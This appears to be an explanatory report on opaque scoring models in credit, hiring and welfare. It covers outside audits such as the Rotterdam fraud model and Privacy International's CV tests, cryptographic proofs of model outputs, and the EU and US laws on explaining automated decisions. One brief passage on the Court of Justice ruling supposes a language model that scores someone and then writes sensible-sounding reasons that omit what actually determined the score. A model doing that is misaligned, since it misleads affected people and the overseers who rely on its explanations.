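A formula can be readable line by line and still be too long to grasp. An additive model with 300 inputs has 300 curves, plus 44,850 grids if it includes every pair of inputs. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Yet even a long additive model has practical advantages over a network. A person can check each curve separately, for instance to see that the one for missed payments never falls. The contributions to one applicant's score also add up exactly, without sampling.

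Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that additive models with very few inputs can miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups. They also found that equally accurate additive models could have contradictory curves, so a curve is weak evidence about people even though it correctly shows what the model does.

Text, speech and video are the hardest cases. A curve for the brightness of one pixel in an interview video would mean nothing. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular kind of bird, and adds up the similarities. Such networks were roughly as accurate as the ones they were built from. But a reader still has to trust the network's measure of similarity, and recognizing birds is very different from judging a job interview. As with CVs, an employer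 can use an opaque model to extract items from the recording and a readable one to score them, but mistakes in the extraction stay hidden.

Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer opaque models, since few customers would pay for each use of a rule list short enough to fit on an index card. Some argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when the person does. The loan model fails this demanding standard because applicants can reduce the share of their credit card limit they use just by getting a higher limit.

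Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker proposal seems easier to defend, because how well readable models compare varies so much. By her account, such a report on the FICO data would have shown no loss of accuracy from using a readable model. If a report did show a large loss, the lender would have a reason for choosing the opaque model that others could examine.

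## What can outsiders establish about a scoring model?

Outsiders need some access to an opaque model before they can judge a lender's reasons for using it. An applicant usually sees only their own result. With query access, someone can submit records and see the scores, but not how the model produces them. With full access, they can inspect the parameters, code and training data. Some companies offer something in between, such as a list of the inputs.

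### One CV, ten scores

In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International signed up as an employer for free trials of Manatal and Talenteria, two recruitment platforms that use AI to score how well applicants match a job. It posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. One staff member applied to all ten legal officer jobs and another to all ten technologist jobs, each using a single CV. Both then repeated this with a CV that ChatGPT had written using their previous jobs and the full text of the listing, according to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026). The scores below come from its *Humanless Resources?*, published in July.

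| Platform and job | Staff member's own CV | ChatGPT's CV |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer | 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 | higher, varying by up to 0.44 |
| Talenteria, technologist | 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10 | 4.57, with one score of 4.4 |
| Manatal, technologist | 28% in eight of ten cases | 55% and 78% |

Employers can have Talenteria sort applicants by score. Privacy International set it to reject anyone below 6 and send anyone from 6 to 9 to an interview. Two of the ten identical legal officer applications scored below 6, so the outcome for this person depended partly on luck. With only ten applications, the true chance of a score below 6 could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Talenteria also applied the sorting rules inconsistently. It rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score, and it left three legal officer applications unsorted.

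A language model's random choice of tokens could have caused the spread without any change to the model's parameters between applications. Talenteria (2026) confirmed in its reply that it was using OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation at the time. The company accepted that scores may vary somewhat and pointed out that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. Manatal did not reply.

ChatGPT's CVs scored higher even though they contained unfilled placeholders, such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]". Privacy International calls this "AI favouritism", but the test can't separate the effect of who wrote the CV from the effect of its wording. ChatGPT had seen the listing and reused its language, while the staff members had kept their own CVs bare. Talenteria denies intentionally favoring AI-written CVs and says that a CV tailored to the listing may score better because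 it contains more matching terms. Testing a CV that a person had tailored to the listing, or one that ChatGPT had written without seeing it, would have helped to settle this. The test establishes that copying the listing's language can matter more than leaving out one's degree. On Talenteria, the technologist's lowest score with ChatGPT's CV was 1.1 points above the highest score with their own.

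Both platforms also wrote a short assessment of each applicant, but neither showed how the assessment became a number. One legal officer application got 7 out of 10, with the comment that the candidate had less than three years of relevant experience, when a higher score required seven years. In another test, Privacy International specified in Manatal that the legal officer should speak at least one of six languages, and the applicant's score rose from 60% to 70% although the CV listed no languages. The software may have treated a CV written in English as evidence that the applicant spoke English, which was one of the six. Someone with only query access can't confirm this, because other calculations could produce the same two scores.

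Outsiders can in principle learn a great deal by querying a model, even the loan model's four parameters, but random variation means that detecting small effects takes many queries. If the scores for one CV have a standard deviation of 0.5, a tester needs about 190 applications under each name to find out whether a certain name lowers an applicant's score by 0.1 points. The answer may also go out of date quickly. Talenteria has since switched to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, changed how it derives its scoring criteria and let recruiters override the scores, and it releases a new version about once a month.

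### Forty items in a pay review

In August 2019, IBM Japan announced that it would use IBM's AI system, Watson, in its pay reviews. The union JMITU asked which items the AI used and what it proposed to managers. The company refused to say, so in April 2020 the union filed a complaint with Tokyo's labor relations commission. In a public response, IBM Japan (2022) described the AI as a supplementary tool that collects data for the people who evaluate employees, and denied that this information leads directly to changes in pay.

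IBM Japan and the union JMITU settled on August 1, 2024. According to the union's statement, *AI不当労働行為事件勝利和解* (2024), IBM Japan agreed to disclose the titles of all the items the AI uses and to explain how they relate to the evaluation criteria in the pay rules. If the union questions a member's pay review on specific grounds, such as a pay cut or a low rating, the company must disclose as much of the AI's proposal as is needed to resolve the question. It must also discuss in good faith any later doubts about the method. HCAMag's *'Remarkable': IBM Japan ordered to disclose AI's role in personnel evaluation* gives the number of items as 40, though its headline wrongly describes the settlement as an order.

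The union can use the list to object to any item that doesn't belong in a pay review. But the settlement doesn't include the parameters. The equivalent list for the loan model would be "credit in use" and "missed payments". No one could learn from it how much each input counts, whether the two interact, or whether a higher value helps or hurts the applicant. JMITU names the grounds, criteria and algorithms behind the AI's evaluations as the next problem.

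The parameters would be hard to work out from disputed cases. If the AI's proposal were a plain weighted sum of the 40 items, it would have 41 parameters including the constant, and 41 sufficiently different cases would determine them. Including all two-way interactions would raise the number of parameters to 821. The union would also need each member's values for the items, which the terms don't guarantee, and it would see proposals only for people with a complaint. The proposals are more useful for testing the company's claim about its managers. If the pay decision matches the AI's proposal in nearly every disputed case, the managers probably rely on the AI more than the company suggests.

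### Ratings that teachers could not recompute

A person may be unable to check their score even with their complete record. Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has raised students' test scores. The district used low ratings as a reason to end teachers' contracts. EVAAS is a statistical model rather than a recent machine-learning system. SAS kept its details secret, and teachers could not reproduce their own ratings.

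In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a teachers' union sued over the district's use of a scoring model to evaluate teachers. A federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and allowed their claim under the constitutional right to due process to go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify.

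Teachers would have had trouble checking their ratings even without the secrecy, because a rating of this kind also depends on other teachers' students. Suppose three classes improve by 4, 6 and 8 points, and a teacher's rating is the class's improvement minus the average, 6. The ratings are −2, 0 and 2. If the district finds an error and corrects the third class's improvement to 5, the average falls to 5 and the ratings become −1, 1 and 0. EVAAS is far more complicated, but the district acknowledged that correcting one teacher's data would similarly mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's rating. A refused borrower who has the loan model's four parameters can check the score with only their own record, while a Houston teacher would have needed the method and the whole district's test results.

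### Inside Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year on average. Some investigations involved home visits, and people could lose their benefits over small errors. The city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data could lead to biased results, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website.

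Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained Rotterdam's scoring model. Such access is rare. Lighthouse Reports (2023) counts more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam handed over a trained model. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city first provided the code, a list of inputs and its own evaluations, and later added the model file. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead. The web page displaying the charts also contained the underlying records, without names, and the city confirmed that it had included them by accident.

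The model consists of 500 boosted trees with up to nine tests each, so it has up to 9,500 thresholds and leaf values. The reporters ran the model on records they had chosen instead of trying to read these values. They first compared the scores of existing groups, such as the men and women in the training data. Then they scored two copies of the data, one with everyone's gender set to male and the other with everyone's set to female, which isolates the effect of the gender input.

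The two methods can give quite different results. Among the actual records, parents appeared in the riskiest tenth almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference for parents therefore came from other inputs that go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. Women's average score was almost 0.02 higher than men's when only gender changed, but only 0.01 higher in the actual records, where women's other inputs partly offset the effect of gender.

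Speaking poor Dutch had a larger effect. When Braun and colleagues set all the inputs on language skills to poor, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they set them to good. Combinations of inputs had even larger effects. The model flagged more than five times as many people when the reporters altered the records to describe migrant mothers as when they altered them to describe single Dutch men. Some altered records may have described people the model would rarely score, such as someone over 60 with a young child. Because the city had trained the model on the same records, the reporters also repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled them and mostly got similar results.

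Age was the most important input, nearly three times as important as the next, and being young raised the score. Yet only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. The training data thus showed that the model was ranking all young recipients on the basis of very few examples, which nobody could have found from the scores alone.

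*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that examining the categories used by Rotterdam's model, and their history in Dutch welfare policy, could have revealed its biases before it was introduced. The list of 315 inputs partly supports this. It includes about 20 on language, as well as caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and anyone could have objected to those without running the model. But the list doesn't show that age mattered most, or that having a child made little difference by itself. Rotterdam could have learned more from a script in its own code that checked whether certain groups were overrepresented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

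Even with the model file and the training records, the reporters could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men, because they didn't have the labels showing who had broken the rules. (In Amsterdam, where the city ran tests on its own data, Lighthouse Reports could make that comparison for wrongful flags.) They did have the city's overall evaluation, which found the model 50% better than random selection. Random checks had found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, so checks on people the model selected might have found one in about 32% of cases and nothing in the other two-thirds. An outside expert who looked at the model's performance called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh for a 50% improvement, but the model was a weak basis for searching people's homes.

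For most of these tests, the reporters needed a large set of realistic records and the freedom to run the model as often as they liked, but they did not need to read its parameters. A city unwilling to publish its model could still let outsiders test it this way.

### Checking a score without seeing the parameters

Cryptography offers a way to prove facts about a model that stays secret. The owner first publishes a commitment, a number that fixes the parameters without revealing them. One classic method uses two public numbers, *g* and *h*. To commit to a parameter *w*, the owner picks a random number *r* and publishes

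*C* = *g*^*w* × *h*^*r*

keeping only the remainder after division by a very large prime number. The random *r* hides *w*, and the owner can't later claim to have committed to a different *w* without solving a mathematical problem that experts believe to be infeasible.

The loan model shows how this works. To avoid decimals, let *U* be ten times the share of credit in use, and multiply the score by 100:

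100*f* = −300 + 20*U* + 50*d* + 15*Ud*

The lender publishes a commitment to each of the four parameters, *C*₁ to *C*₄. The refused applicant has *U* = 9 and *d* = 1, so the score is −300 + 9 × 20 + 50 + 9 × 15 = 65, which is the familiar 0.65. Because multiplying powers adds their exponents, the commitments combine in the same way:

*C*₁ × *C*₂^9 × *C*₃ × *C*₄^9 = *g*^65 × *h*^*R*

Here *R* is the same weighted sum of the lender's four random numbers. The lender gives the applicant the score and *R*. The applicant works out the left side from the published commitments and the right side from the score and *R*. If the two sides match, the score came from the committed parameters, and the applicant has learned nothing about the parameters beyond what the score reveals. The check also fails if the lender used someone else's missed payment, since the applicant does the calculation with their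 own record.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Larger models need more elaborate proofs, because the max function in a neural network and the tests in a decision tree are not weighted sums. Cheating is also possible because the calculation uses remainders after division by a prime number. If the prime were 101, scores of 65 and −36 would leave the same remainder, so a dishonest lender could pass one off as the other. Serious systems therefore prove that every number in the calculation stays within a safe range.

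*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a financial institution could use such proofs in an audit. The institution would prove that its credit scores came from the declared, approved model, and the auditor would check the proof against commitments to the model and to a set of approved records. The auditor would never see the model's parameters.

### Proving fairness and proper training

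The owner can also prove a fairness figure. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) calculate a limit on the gap between two groups from the parameters and a few facts about the population: how much the groups' averages differ on each input, and how far anyone is from their group's average. The limit holds for any population that fits those facts. The owner could instead score a set of test records and prove every score, but this is slow, and the figure may not hold for other people. Zhang, Dong and colleagues produced their proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They estimate that an earlier method that proves individual scores would need 343,000 seconds for a network with only 62,000 parameters.

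The limit applies to the gap between the groups' average outputs, which may differ greatly from the gap in decisions. Suppose a model gives everyone in one group a 26% chance of default and everyone in the other a 28% chance. The averages differ by two percentage points, but a lender with a cutoff of 27% would approve everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a set of boosted trees came from running a stated training procedure on committed data. Repeating the training inside a proof would take a great deal of computation, so the method starts from the finished trees. It follows every training record to its leaf in each tree, then checks that each test in the tree was the best one available and that each leaf has the right value. For 100 trees trained on about 30,000 records of credit-card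 customers, the proof took 22 minutes over a fast local connection and 38 minutes over a slower one, and the two computers had to exchange 61 gigabytes of data.

A proof that a model was trained on the records a lender committed to prevents the lender from adjusting a few parameters by hand after training, but it doesn't show that the records are genuine. A lender could delete the records of every repaid loan in a certain neighborhood, commit to the rest, and still produce a valid proof. Further proofs can show that the data meet particular conditions, but someone has to think to require them.

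### What proofs cost for language models

Proving that a language model produced a given output used to be prohibitively slow. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response, about 1,560 times as long as the model took to generate it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

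Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Its proofs take 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and compares it with FlashProve:

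| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the model tested | 32 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Speed | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | about 111 tokens a second, in batches |
| Size of the proof | about 141 megabytes | about 19 megabytes |
| Hides the parameters | no | yes |
| What it checks | the whole reply, including random choices | one token by default |

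An employer could therefore already prove the score a language model gave a CV. A CV and a job description normally fit within 4,096 tokens, and Solberg puts the cost of a proof of that length at 6.4 cents. FlashProve's default check would cover a single-token score if the employer always takes the most likely token. If the software picks tokens at random, an employer could run the same CV several times and report whichever score it preferred. Sable can prevent this by basing its random choices on a number the employer doesn't control. With a proof of this kind, Privacy International's identical applications could still have received different scores, but the platform could not have chosen which scores to report.

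Sable is meant for models whose parameters are already public. Each proof it produces reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model.

Both systems also prove the output of a modified model, which calculates only with whole numbers to avoid differences in rounding between computers. In a test on encyclopedia text, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely token as the original 86% of the time. FlashProve's version of its model disagreed with the original on 7 to 9% of tokens. The proof doesn't apply to the original model, so an employer would have to score applicants with the whole-number version.

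Some checks require less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes committing to the whole calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then revealing only the numbers along a path through the network. An outsider can check these numbers in about 12 milliseconds, but they include some of the model's parameters.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

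A company could pass an audit with one model and score people with another. The second model might be cheaper to run, or a routine update might have replaced the audited one. *zkComposer* points out that a proof of fairness or quality is then meaningless. The risk is the same in an audit where the company hands over its files.

A commitment helps only if every later score comes with a proof that refers to it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that an owner can reuse a single commitment to a released language model across audits, though each audit requires new calculations. The auditor would publish the commitment with the result, and applicants would check their own proofs against the published commitment.

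Without proofs, an auditor can rescore past applicants with the audited model and compare the results with the scores they originally received. If the company used a different model for 5% of applicants and the two models always disagree, a random sample of 60 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. Collecting the original scores from the applicants would be safer, because the company could alter its records. This method works well for boosted trees, which always give the same record the same score. A language model like the one behind Talenteria's scores can give the same record different scores, so even an honest company would produce mismatches, and the auditor could compare only the averages over many runs.

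Even a proof for every score doesn't show how the scores are used. A bank might feed the proven score into a second model that it never mentioned to the auditor, or a recruiter might ignore the scores of applicants from a particular school. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the scores with the final decisions.

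## What must evaluators explain by law?

Companies rarely disclose how they score people unless forced to, as IBM Japan was by a union's complaint. In the European Union, someone refused by an automated system can demand an explanation of how it used their data. American lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit, but no federal law gives rejected job applicants a general right to reasons.

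### A phone contract for €10 a month

A phone company in Austria refused a woman, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why led to the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which settles much of what an explanation of such an assessment must contain.

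Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of its assessment of CK. D&B had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". It challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had broken the law. The company disclosed nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had complied. CK took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court.

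The judges there noticed that D&B's information contradicted the outcome. The score it had disclosed showed very good credit standing, while the assessment used for the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. They feared that if nobody could check an explanation, any company could give a false one. They therefore asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. His or her list can be applied to the refused applicant in the loan example:

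| What the expert asked for | Equivalent in the loan example |
|---|---|
| the personal data used | 90% of credit in use, one missed payment |
| the mathematical formula | −3 + 2*u* + 0.5*d* + 1.5*ud* |
| the value assigned to the person for each factor | 1.8 for credit use, 0.5 for the missed payment, 1.35 for the two together |
| the ranges within which different data get the same value | none, since any change in credit use alters the score |
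| scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after | for example, −1.8 for someone with 20% of credit in use and one missed payment |

The last item would let CK check the rest. A false formula can reproduce one person's score. For example, −3 + 1.92*u* + 1.92*d*, which weights the inputs equally, also gives the refused applicant 0.65, but it gives −0.70 to the person in the last row, whose real score is −1.8. Someone couldn't detect the false formula from their own score alone, but could with a few other people's records and scores. However, those records are private too.

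### What the Court of Justice required

The Vienna judges sent their questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022. The Court paused the case until it had decided *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency. In December 2023, it ruled in *SCHUFA* that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. Without that ruling, a credit agency could have argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision, while the lender could have said it didn't know how the agency had calculated the number.

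The right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. People subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In many cases they can also demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot use these rights effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

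The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company that evaluates a person automatically must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to that person's data to get the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which personal data the company used. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself. The company must explain the result even if its calculation is complicated.

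The judgment suggests that a company might explain a credit score well enough by telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The refused loan applicant could be told that the lender would have approved the loan if they had been using 43% of their credit, or if they had not missed the payment. These are counterfactual explanations, so a company can meet this part of the standard even with a neural network that nobody can read. The Court left open which changes the company has to mention.

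CK could use her ordinary right to see her personal data to get the credit profile the phone company had relied on. The same right lets people check whether their data are correct. If the real assessment differed from the one D&B had described to her, D&B also had to explain the difference. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or require D&B to give CK everything she would need to recalculate her score.

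A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law generally denied access when it would expose a business secret, but the Court held that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

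An official with the time and skill to look can therefore make the comparison that CK could not, and could catch a false formula like the one above from a handful of scores. The City of Vienna accepted an explanation that contradicted the decision it was supposed to explain. More than five years passed between the first ruling in CK's favor and the judgment of the Court of Justice.

The words "actually applied" could matter for newer systems. If a language model scores someone and then writes clear, sensible reasons that leave out what determined the score, those reasons do not appear to meet the standard.

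### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation already apply?

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply to an employer whose recruiters look at a score and then decide for themselves. The right in the EU's AI Act (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) is broader. It covers decisions that a deployer, meaning an organization using an AI system, makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. High-risk systems include most of those that score people for credit, jobs, education or public benefits. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so a case like CK's would still fall under the GDPR.

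Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028.

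It is less clear whether the delay extends to Article 86. A rejected applicant could argue that it doesn't because, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to the briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone apply from August 2, 2026.

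An employer could reply that Article 86 protects people only against decisions based on high-risk systems, and that no system is legally high-risk yet. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and has therefore been postponed. The applicant might answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which anyone can already read.

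The applicant's argument about the dates is stronger, so Article 86 appears to be in force. But the employer's point about Article 6 is still a serious obstacle to using Article 86 before December 2027. Until a court settles the question, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim where it applies.

The AI Act exempts systems on the market before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly, and SRD Rechtsanwälte note that this cutoff moves with the new dates. An employer that bought a scoring tool in 2026 and left it unchanged could argue in 2028 that the rules still don't cover the tool. Models that need regular retraining may lose the exemption sooner, depending on what counts as a significant change.

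### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender must name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to credit. It can't simply reply that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

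The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A letter to a refused borrower that mentions only "credit in use" would meet this part of the rules without stating how much lower the figure should have been. Regulation B therefore requires less than a counterfactual explanation provides, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

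The commentary describes two acceptable ways for lenders that use scoring systems to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or compared with all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first, so two lenders with the same model could both follow the commentary and send the same person different lists of reasons.

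The first method is easy to use with the additive version of the loan model, −3.76 + 3.02*u* + 1.57*d*. Suppose people who only just pass average 0.7 for credit use and 0.4 for missed payments. Relative to these averages, the refused applicant's credit use adds 3.02 × 0.2 = 0.60 to the risk score, and the missed payment adds 1.57 × 0.6 = 0.94. The missed payment is therefore the first reason. For the original model, the lender would first have to split the interaction's effect between the two inputs, for example with Shapley values. The commentary doesn't settle whether the results would be "substantially similar" to those of a method designed for separate factors.

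The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees Regulation B, took the position in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if their technology is too opaque for them to identify any. It also warned that explanation software may only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which might be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real reason is something else.

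These circulars set out the bureau's reading of existing law. The Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, so that duty would remain if the bureau withdrew the circulars. Lenders would then have less official guidance on how thoroughly to check an explanation method.

### Mobley v. Workday

People turned down for jobs often don't know whether a model scored them, as the largest American lawsuit over hiring software shows. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in a California federal court in February 2023. He alleges that the company's screening tools put applicants at a disadvantage because of their race, age or disability, though no court has found that they did.

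Judge Rita Lin's rulings so far have been about which claims can proceed. According to the National Law Review, she treated Workday as an agent of the employers that use its automated screening, so a vendor might be liable as well as its customers. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), this required meeting only a "low bar".

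The plaintiffs amended their complaint in March 2026. They alleged that Workday's tools used information that could reveal a disability, such as breaks in employment and medical leave (HR Dive, 2026). On June 22, Lin dismissed part of the amended case but let claims under California's discrimination law continue, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

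More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's main arguments. Workday says that employers choose whether to switch on the three disputed features, and that their own recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that "there is no evidence" the features scored, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

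That argument shows how much a basic notice would matter. Applicants who don't know that a score exists can't ask for the reasons behind it, and may have trouble proving that they belong to a group defined as people who received one.

Workday also argues that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about the features' effect, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever software the employer used. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success at the same employers before and after a feature was enabled, or rescore the same CVs with only the signs of age changed.

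The plaintiffs' expert apparently could not make such a comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Workday, the expert did not analyze age because the data disclosed in the case did not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. Lin is due to hear both requests on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members would have to bring their age claims individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

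### Kistler v. Eightfold

In a second lawsuit, filed in January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik seek to give applicants access to their scores without having to prove discrimination. They sued Eightfold, a hiring-software company whose employees ran one of the language-model comparisons described earlier. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that the company collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and secretly scores them from 0 to 5. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a human reads their applications.

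The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's output is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers reports used for employment as well as credit. If they are right, an employer would have to tell applicants about the report and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute mistakes. The National Law Review notes that willful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 each, and that plaintiffs don't have to show that the scores were biased.

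Eightfold denies the allegations. In April 2026, it asked the federal court now handling the case to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software that lets employers analyze information for their own internal use, and that the Act doesn't cover such software. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also collects information from other sources, including social media, so part of the dispute is about where the data come from.

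In 2024, the CFPB issued guidance applying the Act to some hiring scores, a position closer to the plaintiffs'. The bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025, Built In reports, so the plaintiffs have to rely on the statute itself.

A victory for them would be most useful to people whose data is wrong, and wrong data is also the strongest ground for overturning a score. An applicant might discover that the software had merged their work history with someone else's. But the disclosure might not reveal why a correct history led to a score of 2 instead of 4, because a right to see and correct a report is different from a right to know the reasons for a score.

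### State and city rules

States and cities have begun to fill some of the gaps for workers:

| Place | Applies from | What employers must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | results of a yearly bias audit, and notice to candidates that they use an AI tool |
| Connecticut | October 1, 2026 | whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | notices about AI use, under a narrower law than the one it replaces |
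| California (SB 947) | July 1, 2027 | notice after a firing or disciplinary decision that relied mainly on an automated system |

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit and at least ten business days' notice before an employer uses such a tool. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The audit compares groups' results, for example by dividing the share of each group that scores above the median by the highest group's share. In the comparison run by Eightfold's employees, GPT-4o's ratio for Black applicants would be 0.86. This ratio can show a difference between groups, but it doesn't explain any individual's score. The required audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not detect the age bias alleged against Workday.

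In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Mills writes that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines.

Connecticut's employers must report the role of AI in mass layoffs to the state's labor department, and they can't use AI as a defense against a discrimination claim. Colorado repealed its original AI law and replaced it with the one due in January, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*.

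California's SB 947, which became law on September 30, 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, but it doesn't cover hiring. It succeeded SB 7, an earlier bill on automated decisions at work that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed partly because it overlapped with new state privacy rules, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*.

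CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows how the bill changed in the legislature. Earlier versions would have let workers obtain a copy of their own data from the last 12 months that the system mainly used. The final version lets them request only a description of the data. A worker who learns that the system used "customer ratings" can object to that input but can't see that one of the ratings belongs to a colleague. Legislators also removed a provision that let workers sue for damages. The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

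The federal government has moved in the other direction. In a June 2026 memo, the Justice Department argued that federal enforcement guidelines on disparate impact, an unjustified difference in results between groups whether or not anyone intended it, conflict with the main employment discrimination law. Mills reports that 14 state attorneys general responded in September by declaring disparate impact claims lawful. The dispute is especially important for machine-learned models because nobody chose their parameters, which makes intent hard to prove.

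### Better models or better letters?

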